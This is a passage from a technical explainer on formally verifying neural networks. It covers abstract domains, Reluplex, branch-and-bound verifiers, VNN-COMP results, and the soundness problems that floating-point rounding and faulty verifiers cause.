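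Other methods relax several ReLUs jointly. Urban reproduces an example by Singh, Ganvir, Püschel and Vechev (2019) that uses exactly the region of y1 and y2 in the two-input network. Since x1 and x2 lie between -1 and 1, that region is a diamond in which |y1| + |y2| is at most 2. For any number y, 2·ReLU(y) - y equals |y|, so

2·ReLU(y1) + 2·ReLU(y2) - y1 - y2 ≤ 2.

The first two terms are 2f, and y1 + y2 is 2·x1. So f is at most x1 + 1, which again gives 2.

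| Method | Range for f | Proves "f is at most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | No |
| Zonotope | -1 to 3 | No |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | 0 to 3 | No |
| Triangles, solved exactly | 0 to 3 | No |
| Bounds in terms of each neuron's inputs | 0 to 2 | Yes |
| Two ReLUs relaxed jointly | 0 to 2 | Yes |
| True range | 0 to 2 | |

Joint relaxations take more computation because k ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations of on and off. For larger groups, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues therefore approximated the best joint relaxation instead of computing it. They combined their method with DeepPoly and tested it on networks of up to 100,000 neurons, where the combination proved more than DeepPoly alone. The technique is most useful when a linear bound narrowly misses the required limit, as the bound of 3 does here.

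### What the early systems could prove

The early experiments mostly examined local robustness on MNIST's handwritten digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation size ε of 0.1 lets every pixel change simultaneously by up to a tenth of the full range.

In 2018 DeepZ proved robustness at ε = 0.1 for 97% of the images it examined on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking an average of 133 seconds per image. At the time, methods that had to give a definite answer could handle only far smaller networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which runs a zonotope analysis and, if the result is inconclusive, passes the bounds to an exact solver. RefineZono's developers tested the exact version on an MNIST network with 150 neurons, at ε up to 0.03.

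The DeepPoly paper compared four systems on an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons in six layers, at six values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03. It used the first 100 test images, leaving out any that the network misclassified. DeepPoly proved the most properties and ran fastest. DeepZ and Fast-Lin, an earlier linear-bound method, proved the same properties as each other, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast. AI2 proved the fewest and was the slowest. All four proved fewer properties as ε grew. Some of the paper's larger MNIST and colour-photograph networks, which had up to 88,500 hidden neurons, were trained to be easier to verify, so success on those is weak evidence of success on an ordinary network of the same size.

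DeepPoly also provided the first proofs that a classifier's label stays the same when the image is rotated. A single box around all the rotated images would be far too large, so the analyser divided the range of angles into small parts, computed an interval for every pixel in each part, and ran DeepPoly on each resulting box.

Newer implementations of the same domain handle much larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which works out in advance the parts of the calculation that depend only on the network's architecture. It ran DeepPoly on image classifiers with 2.94 million and 13.6 million neurons, whereas the other DeepPoly implementations tested handled at most about 968,000. Scepter computes the same bounds as an ordinary implementation, only faster, so its bounds for the largest network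 may still be too loose to prove a useful property.

### Aircraft braking distance

Aircraft manufacturers have reason to want such proofs for neural networks that estimate braking distance. An on-board computer can use an estimate made before landing to warn the crew of a runway overrun. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, explains on behalf of Airbus that the approved physical models usually need too much memory and computing power to run on board. A small neural network, called a surrogate, can imitate the physical model instead. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so engineers can state meaningful properties over their whole operating range. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, verified monotonicity for a braking-distance network, a kind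 of property that might require that a higher landing speed never gives a shorter estimate.

Urban used the same problem in a talk at Airbus to compare abstract domains. The network is a toy example with 12 ReLUs in four layers and six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. It compares an estimated distance with the runway length, here 2,500, and chooses between "landing" and "go around". The property is that the network chooses "landing" for all inputs in the box from -1 to 1, on the network's scaled units. This requires the "landing" score minus the "go around" score to stay positive. The difference equals twice the runway length minus twice the estimated distance, so each lower bound on it gives an upper bound on the distance:

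| Domain | Range for the difference in scores | Longest distance allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | -6,171 to 5,000 | 5,586 |
| Symbolic | -6,171 to 5,000 | 5,586 |
| DeepPoly | -1,425 to 9,072 | 3,212 |
| Symbolic and DeepPoly combined | 670 to 5,000 | 2,165 |

The symbolic domain keeps an exact formula for each weighted sum but starts over with a new variable at each unstable ReLU, and on this network it does no better than intervals. Only the combined analysis proves the property. It takes the better of the two bounds at every neuron, so each improvement also tightens the relaxations in later layers. Intersecting only the two final ranges would give -1,425 to 5,000, which is too wide to prove it. Running the network on one corner of the box gives a distance of about 1,864, so the true maximum is at least that large, and the combined bound of 2,165 overshoots it by at most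 16%.

DeepPoly's bounds can get worse when the input set shrinks, which is another reason to combine it with another abstract domain. In the two-input network, suppose x1 lies in [-0.9, 1] instead of [-1, 1]. The range of y1 and y2 is then [-1.9, 2]. Since u now exceeds -l, DeepPoly switches λ from 0 to 1 for both ReLUs. The lower bound on f becomes y1 + y2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as -1.8, compared with 0 on the larger box. Intersecting with intervals restores the bound of 0. Urban found the same effect in the braking-distance network, where the range for one score widened from [-1,362, 3,886] to [-2,159, 4,481] on part of the input box.

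Urban also checked whether a change in altitude alone could alter the decision when the runway length is 1,864, and found two inputs that differ only in altitude and lead to different decisions. To check this property, the analyser repeatedly divided the input box until each piece was simple enough to examine or reached a minimum size. At one setting, intervals covered 84.4% of the input space in 64.67 seconds. DeepPoly covered all of it in 2.65 seconds, and the combined domain did so in 2.10 seconds. Intervals take less computation per piece, but they left so many pieces undecided that the whole analysis took far longer.

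These results come from a network with 12 ReLUs, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about the networks Airbus might fly.

### Choosing a domain

Linear bounds are a sensible first choice for most fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks. Intervals are worth trying first if the network was trained with them, since such training keeps interval bounds tight, or if nothing else fits in memory. On an ordinary deep network, intervals usually give a range too wide to use. But they take very little compute, so an auditor can still intersect them with the results of another domain.

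The size of the network determines which analyses are practical. Computing linear bounds requires storing a matrix of coefficients as well as the weights, and memory is often a tighter limit than time. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons had about 4 gigabytes of weights, but CROWN needed about 27 gigabytes to analyse a batch of 2,048 inputs. Dividing the matrices between two processors halved the memory needed on each. For deeper networks, dividing only the stored weights is safer. This reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers and gave the same bounds as one processor.

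The best use of any remaining time depends on the number of inputs. With six inputs, as in the braking-distance network, it is practical to divide the input box and analyse each piece, and the speed of each analysis then matters a great deal. Using the same division procedure and the same DeepPoly bounds, Scepter proved all 80 properties of a simulated drone controller within 19 seconds each, while a slower implementation proved only 12 in 25 seconds each. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving the range of each pixel once would create 2^784 pieces. For images it's usually better to improve the relaxation, by tuning the slopes or relaxing ReLUs jointly, or to split on the ReLUs by branch and bound.

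An auditor can judge whether a domain is too coarse by comparing its bound with the worst output a search can find. In the two-input network, trying a few inputs finds f = 2, well below the interval bound of 4. A large gap can also mean that the search was poor, so it helps to run several thousand permitted inputs and record the sign of each ReLU's input. If the analysis classes as unstable many ReLUs that are on for every sampled input, its ranges are probably too wide, and the first layer where this happens is the place to use a more precise domain. If the ranges closely match the sampled values in every layer and the bound still breaks the limit, the property may well be false, and searching harder for a counterexample is a better use of time than trying a more precise domain.

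## Getting an exact answer by splitting cases

Linear bounds show that f is at most 3, which does not settle whether it is at most 2.5. The bounds are loose because both ReLUs are unstable, so each relaxation has to cover "on" and "off" at once. A verifier can instead split a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case, and the ReLU is exactly linear within each case. For a ReLU network, enough splits always lead to a definite answer, because the network is linear once every ReLU has a fixed state. The practical problem is to reach that answer with few splits.

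### Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, an influential early verifier of this kind. It extends the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm that adjusts a trial assignment of values until every linear equation and limit holds. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex gives it two variables, y for its input and a for its output, and at first requires only that a is not negative.

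To search the two-input network for a violation, Reluplex might start with x1 = x2 = 0 and a1 = a2 = 1.3, so that f is 2.6. All the linear constraints hold, but y1 and y2 are both 0, so a1 and a2 should be 0 too. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, by changing either y or a so that a = max(0, y), and then restores the linear equations. A repair can break another ReLU. Here, raising both y1 and y2 to 1.3 would require x1 = 1.3, which is outside the box. If the same ReLU keeps breaking after several repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where y is at most 0 and one where y is at least 0. This "lazy" splitting helps because many ReLUs never need a split.

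Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each and were about ten times as large as any network that earlier methods had verified. They began with eight simple properties and a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the linear-programming solver Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose solvers for logic and arithmetic solved at most two each.

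The ACAS Xu checks that once took days are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. König (2025) explains in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still has the simplex method at its core. The leading verifiers rely on bound propagation instead.

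### Branch and bound

Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases. For each case, the verifier computes a bound. If the bound meets the limit, the case is closed. Otherwise the verifier splits the case in two, usually after a quick search for a counterexample. It stops when it finds a counterexample or has no open cases left. On the two-input network, linear bounds give:

| Case | Upper bound on f | Next step |
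|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | Split on y1 |
| y1 ≤ 0 | 0.5(x1 - x2) + 1 ≤ 2 | Closed |
| y1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on y2 |
| y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | Closed |
| y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | Closed |

Three closed cases prove that f is at most 2, and therefore at most 2.5. There are four activation patterns, but the verifier did not have to separate the two in which y1 is off. The method is practical on larger networks because one bound can close many patterns.

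The amount of computation each bound takes matters as much as the number of cases. α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, uses CROWN's linear bounds, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases at once. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the ReLUs' lower bounds. The β, from *Beta-CROWN* (2021), lets the bounds account for the splits.

Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on 2·x1 + x2 in the case y1 ≤ 0. The maximum over the whole box is 3, at (1, 1), but y1 is 2 there, so that point belongs to the other case. β-CROWN subtracts β·y1 from the expression, where β ≥ 0. Since y1 is never positive in this case, the subtraction cannot lower the expression, so an upper bound on the new expression also holds for the old one. With β = 1, the new expression is 2·x1 + x2 - (x1 + x2) = x1, which is at most 1. This is the exact maximum for the case, at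 (1, -1). The verifier uses gradients to find good values of α and β. When every ReLU has a fixed state, the best β values give the exact maximum, so branch and bound with these bounds can be complete.

A verifier can also use a failed bound to shrink the problem. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN that discards the parts of a case where the bounds already rule out a violation. In the example, f is at most x1 + 2, so f can exceed 2.5 only if x1 is above 0.5. On the remaining part of the box, y1 and y2 lie between -0.5 and 2, and the linear bound becomes 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This is below 2.5, so the property is proved without a split. The developers report that the technique cut problem size and running time by more than half on networks that act as Lyapunov functions.

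For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the splitting to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises linear functions when some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU with input range [l, u] gets a variable z that is 0 or 1, and the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ y, a ≤ u·z, a ≤ y - l(1 - z).

The constraints force a to be 0 and y to be at most 0 when z is 0, and they force a to equal y when z is 1. If the solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become the triangle relaxation, so this encoding is another way to start from a loose bound and make it exact.

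### Learning from failed cases

Plain branch and bound can refute the same combination of ReLU states repeatedly in different parts of the search. SAT solvers, which check whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, avoid similar repetition through conflict-driven clause learning. When a set of guesses leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the guesses responsible and records a clause, which is a rule that forbids that combination from then on.

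NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer introduced in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), applies this to networks. It represents whether each ReLU is on with a true-or-false variable. The solver guesses states for some ReLUs and uses bounds to check whether a violation is still possible. Suppose it guesses that ReLU 1 is on and ReLUs 2 and 3 are off, and the bounds rule out a violation. If this result depended only on the guesses for ReLUs 1 and 3, the solver learns the clause "ReLU 1 is off or ReLU 3 is on". Later, when ReLU 2 is on, setting ReLU 1 to on forces ReLU 3 to on, so the solver doesn't have to examine the ruled-out combination again.

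α,β-CROWN learns from refuted cases in a similar way but writes the lesson as an inequality. With the z variables above, the same clause is z1 ≤ z3. The verifier can add such inequalities to its bounds, and these then tighten the result even in cases where it hasn't fixed either ReLU.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. Here, the activation pattern of a counterexample is such a proof, because a linear program can check whether any permitted input with that pattern breaks the property.

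The standard way to show this is to translate a known NP-complete problem, and for ReLU networks 3-SAT works well. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Let each x be a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause above becomes the neuron

ReLU(1 - x1 - x2 - (1 - x3)) = ReLU(x3 - x1 - x2).

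For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, each clause neuron outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 when it is true. If the network's output is 1 minus the sum of these values, it equals 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

The network also has to rule out inputs such as 0.5. For each x, the quantity ReLU(x) - ReLU(2x - 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and positive in between. A second output adds these up. An input violates the specification if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, and such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula. VNN-COMP has a benchmark based on the same idea. Ladner and colleagues describe its networks, which have one hidden layer and encode formulas with up to 100 variables.

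The translation does not establish how slow a verifier must be, so theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic published its result as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means growth slower than 2^(cn) for every such c. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support.

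One of them, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), studied verification for networks with few inputs. It concluded that enumerating the regions where the network is linear was close to the best possible method for several problems if the hypothesis held. The paper's translations between problems are still valid, but they no longer show that enumeration is close to the best possible, so a much faster method may exist.

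NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms remains open. A running time that grows more slowly than exponentially can still be very long. For instance, 2^√n would mean 2^100 steps for 10,000 variables. The new algorithm also doesn't directly speed up verifiers. To use it, someone would have to encode the network's arithmetic in true-or-false variables, and the resulting formula could have far more variables than the network has unstable ReLUs.

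### The verification competition

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so only experiments can show how well verifiers perform on networks that people train. VNN-COMP provides the broadest comparison. Participants propose benchmarks, each with its own networks, specifications and time limits, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

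The July 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track, with 3,373 checks in total. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points:

| Verifier | Place | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
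| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple is a baseline that searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that splitting matters mainly for proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor and the designers of some benchmarks had removed properties that CROWN could prove by itself. But on ACAS Xu, where nobody had removed such properties, SuperSimple still proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

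Vibecheck, the runner-up, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques above, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound on a graphics processor. A team that needs a verifier for an unusual architecture may now be able to build one much faster, but it would have to establish that the code is sound.

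In 2025, the main track had 16 benchmarks and a maximum of 1,600 points. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, NeuralSAT 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. When the organisers allowed a tiny numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples, the scores became 1,600.0, 1,360.1 and 1,218.5, and the ranking stayed the same. α,β-CROWN had already won the previous four years, according to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. It is also available outside research, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run it from the company's software.

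A tool can get a high score while leaving many checks unfinished. On a 2026 benchmark of difficult image classifiers, α,β-CROWN completed 38 of 60 checks and received the full 100 points because no other tool completed more. The developers also see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their settings, so an auditor with a new network may get worse results.

König instead tested verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each. The study took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. On the MNIST networks with ReLUs and no pooling layers, at least one of three GPU verifiers solved 2,308 of 2,500 checks at ε = 0.012, but all three succeeded on only 948 of them. The verifiers have changed since, but the result is a good reason to try a second one before giving up on a property.

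### Why parameter counts mislead

The networks in both competitions ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A reader might conclude that verifiers can now handle networks with 138 million parameters, but the count says little about how hard a check is. Four benchmarks from 2026 illustrate this:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
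| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Image generator (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 95.2% |
| Small-image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80.0% |

The image generators include the largest networks in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved 20 of their 21 checks. The generators have only five inputs, each confined to a small range. The time limits differ, so the percentages don't measure the effect of input dimension precisely.

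Difficulty also depends on the specification. For the 138-million-parameter network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, some specifications let one pixel change and others let all 150,528 input values change. In another benchmark, networks of up to 67 million parameters have two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide, since a stable ReLU never needs a split. A benchmark called Relusplitter makes this very clear. It takes a network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. For example, if y always lies between 1 and 3, a verifier can treat ReLU(y) as y. But y also equals

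2 + ReLU(y - 2) - ReLU(2 - y),

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. The designers gave the rewritten networks three times the time limit because they are harder to verify, although their outputs haven't changed. When an auditor reports the size of a verified network, the number of unstable ReLUs and the number and range of the varying inputs belong beside the parameter count.

### Choosing what to split

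A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLU states. In the two-input network, halving the range of x1 gives an upper bound of 4/3 for the negative half and 8/3 for the positive half. Halving the positive half again gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes prove that f is at most 2.5. Starting with x2 takes four boxes, because the bounds for both halves exceed 2.5 and each half must be split again.

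Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. It also works on networks without ReLUs, because smaller boxes tighten the relaxation of any smooth activation function. PyRAT splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLUs for larger ReLU networks. Splitting ReLUs is also better when the limit to be proved is exactly the true maximum. For example, it proves that f is at most 2 with the same three cases as before. Splitting inputs never proves this with linear bounds, because the box that contains the corner (1, 1) always includes points on both sides of y2 = 0, and its bound stays slightly above 2 however small the box becomes.

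The order of splits can decide whether a run finishes. One common method, which König describes for an early branch-and-bound verifier, computes quick bounds for the possible splits and chooses the split that gives the tightest bounds. Looking further ahead gives better choices but takes more time at every step. An auditor can compare the available splitting rules on a few properties, then use the best one for the rest.

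An auditor can reasonably stop when the worst bound among the open cases has barely moved for a long time while the number of cases keeps growing. That bound is still a sound bound on the output, so if the run on the two-input network had stopped after its first split, it would still have proved that f is at most 3. With input splitting, the auditor can also report which part of the input box the verifier has settled.

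A timeout means that the property is undecided, and counting it as a failure can distort comparisons. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. Ladner and colleagues give the results for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
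|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, since every undecided image might turn out to be robust. The standard network has clearly higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust and just harder to verify. An audit should therefore report proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately, together with the verifier's version, the hardware and the time limit. A later auditor with a faster verifier can then retry the undecided cases.

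## Checking that the verifier can be trusted

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but when the verifier reports a proof, the user usually gets only the word "unsatisfiable" and has to trust the software. That software may contain a bug, round a bound in the wrong direction, or use an unsound transfer function. Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed system if that system computes something slightly different from the network in the proof.

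An unsound transfer function is easy to write. In the two-input network, DeepPoly's upper line for each ReLU is 0.5y + 1. If a programmer leaves out the 1, the upper bound on f becomes 0.5·y1 + 0.5·y2 = x1, and the verifier wrongly certifies that f is at most 1, even though f is 2 at the input (1, 0). Testing would quickly reveal this mistake, but an error that affects only an unusual operation or a narrow range of inputs could go unnoticed for years.

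### Rounding and the order of operations

Because computers round the result of almost every operation, the order of a calculation can change its result. In the usual 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Floating-point arithmetic can round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. A check that the sum is at most 0.6 can then fail in one order and pass in another. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the software picks an order that runs fast. That order can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

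*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. It is practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed network might produce, whatever order the hardware does the arithmetic operations in. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic gives only theoretical soundness, because the proof is still about the ideal network.

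In one study, researchers tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, DeepZ and β-CROWN, on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One of these networks classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. In one GPU setup, changing the batch size was enough to switch the network between these two accuracies. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least some of the networks, so none was sound in practice.

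Those networks were built to deceive, and rounding matters much less for ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes with exact fractions. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin between two scores can change as the input moves. The label cannot change within a distance ε if

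margin > L·ε

for every competing label. With a margin of 0.8, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the margin only has to exceed 0.6, so the certifier approves the input.

Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers, but only at tiny values of ε, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual values, a search around the certified test images found none. Murray then altered the weights, with little effect on the networks' accuracy. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images for the altered MNIST network, and the search showed that 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, it found 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. Although rounding is a minor concern for an honestly trained network with comfortable margins, it is therefore a serious one when the supplier of the weights has a reason to mislead the auditor.

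### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP gives some idea of how often verifiers are wrong in practice. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published the results under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when the organisers replayed it. The tolerant rule allowed an error of 0.000001. The tolerant rule accepts more counterexamples, so it also exposes more claimed proofs as wrong:

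| Verifier | Incorrect results, strict rule | Incorrect results, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. SobolBox made the most errors, but its developer describes its "unsatisfiable" results as "high-confidence but unsound". The tool samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and returns "unsatisfiable" if none of them breaks the limit. The range it finds lies inside the true range of outputs, so it can't prove that every output stays within the limit. NNV also has a mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Both tools report these results as "unsatisfiable", the same word used for a proof.

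Under the strict rule, on a benchmark of 200 CIFAR-100 specifications, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 specifications counted as both proved and refuted. NNV ranked first on that benchmark under the strict rule and last under the tolerant one.

The organisers changed the procedure for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers replay it with fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the answer in borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network. An auditor should treat such cases as undecided.

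A high error count can also have a harmless cause. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect results in 2026, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. An auditor would notice that kind of error when replaying the counterexample. A false proof is harder to notice because it is only discovered if somebody finds a counterexample.

### Tests with known answers

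*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem with networks for which the right answer is known in advance. Each network was trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs while classifying most others correctly and robustly. Ordinary attacks rarely find these planted counterexamples, so a verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is false. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

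The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of the benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025. It had 50 specifications, all with counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. These false proofs account for most of both tools' errors in the table. Under the strict rule, they had received full points.

The 2026 version of the benchmark had 60 specifications, and only some of them had planted counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, the verifier written with a coding agent, gave none on this or any other benchmark in the main track.

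The correct answers for most benchmarks are unknown. In 2026, on a benchmark of small image-recognition Transformers, a verifier called ACT claimed to prove all 200 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the top score. But the designers had removed most specifications for which an attack succeeded, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT's other 77 proofs may be genuine, but its ten incorrect results on other benchmarks are a reason to be careful.

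### Remedies and their costs

The standard protection against the verifier's own rounding errors is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact value. Szász and colleagues proved that these intervals also contain the deployed network's outputs if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. If the order is unknown or varies, this guarantee is lost, and sorting the numbers by size doesn't restore it. The researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

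Outward rounding also makes bounds looser, since the allowances add up over many operations. Murray ran GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that accounts for rounding, on five image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic. It certified almost nothing on four of them. Some tools protect against rounding errors only in certain modes. PyRAT's developers, for instance, claim floating-point soundness only for runs that don't use a graphics processor.

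Murray's own method adds a separate allowance for rounding in the deployed network. The condition becomes, in outline,

margin > L·ε + D,

where D bounds how far rounding can move the margin at any input within ε. In the example above, the margin of 0.8 is enough only if D is below 0.2. The method rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. It certifies fewer inputs than a check that ignores rounding, but the loss was small on every model except CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of it. The theory covers networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, such as ReLU, and therefore excludes the sigmoid and tanh. It also assumes standard rounding rules, so an auditor has to confirm that the deployed software follows them.

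Formally verifying the certifier protects against programming errors, but the guarantee holds only under the assumptions of the theorem proved. Tobler and colleagues' certifier issued false certificates because its theorem assumed a network that computes with real numbers. Murray checked the theory of the new method in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

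The verifier can also write out a proof that a small, independent program can check. A proof that f is at most 2.5 would list the three closed cases from branch and bound, with a short calculation for each. For example, when both ReLUs are on, f equals 2·x1. The proof gives the multiplier 2 for the constraint x1 ≤ 1, and the checker confirms that 2·x1 ≤ 2, which is below 2.5. The checker also confirms that the three cases cover every input and that each relaxation is valid. These checks need only simple arithmetic, which the checker can do with exact fractions.

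An auditor with such a proof file needs to trust only the much smaller checker, not the verifier. However, the verifier must record its reasoning for every case, and a hard problem can have an enormous number of cases. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, so most results today come without a proof. Unless the checker also models rounding, a proof applies only to an ideal network with exact arithmetic.

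In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (November 2025), Gu, Singh and Singh addressed unsound transfer functions by having a language model write the functions and accepting only those that passed a soundness check. One test case was HardSigmoid, an activation function that is 0 below -3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. They knew of no published DeepPoly rule for it that was sound for all inputs.

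The language model proposes several rules in a small special-purpose language. A parser rejects malformed ones, and a second model tries to repair them. A solver for logic and arithmetic then checks whether a rule is sound for every possible shape. If it isn't, the first model receives a counterexample and a score for how far the rule is from being sound, and tries again. The process found a sound rule for HardSigmoid, and its rules for common activation functions gave results about as precise as those from rules written by experts.

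The auditor doesn't have to trust the language model here, because the solver determines what is accepted. This is a stronger guarantee than a clean competition record like Vibecheck's, but it covers only one component. The auditor still has to trust the solver, the compiler that turns the rule into running code, and that code's handling of rounding.

### A checklist for reading a verification report

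- Ask what "proved" means for each result. If the tool sampled inputs or gave a probabilistic guarantee, record the result as a test.
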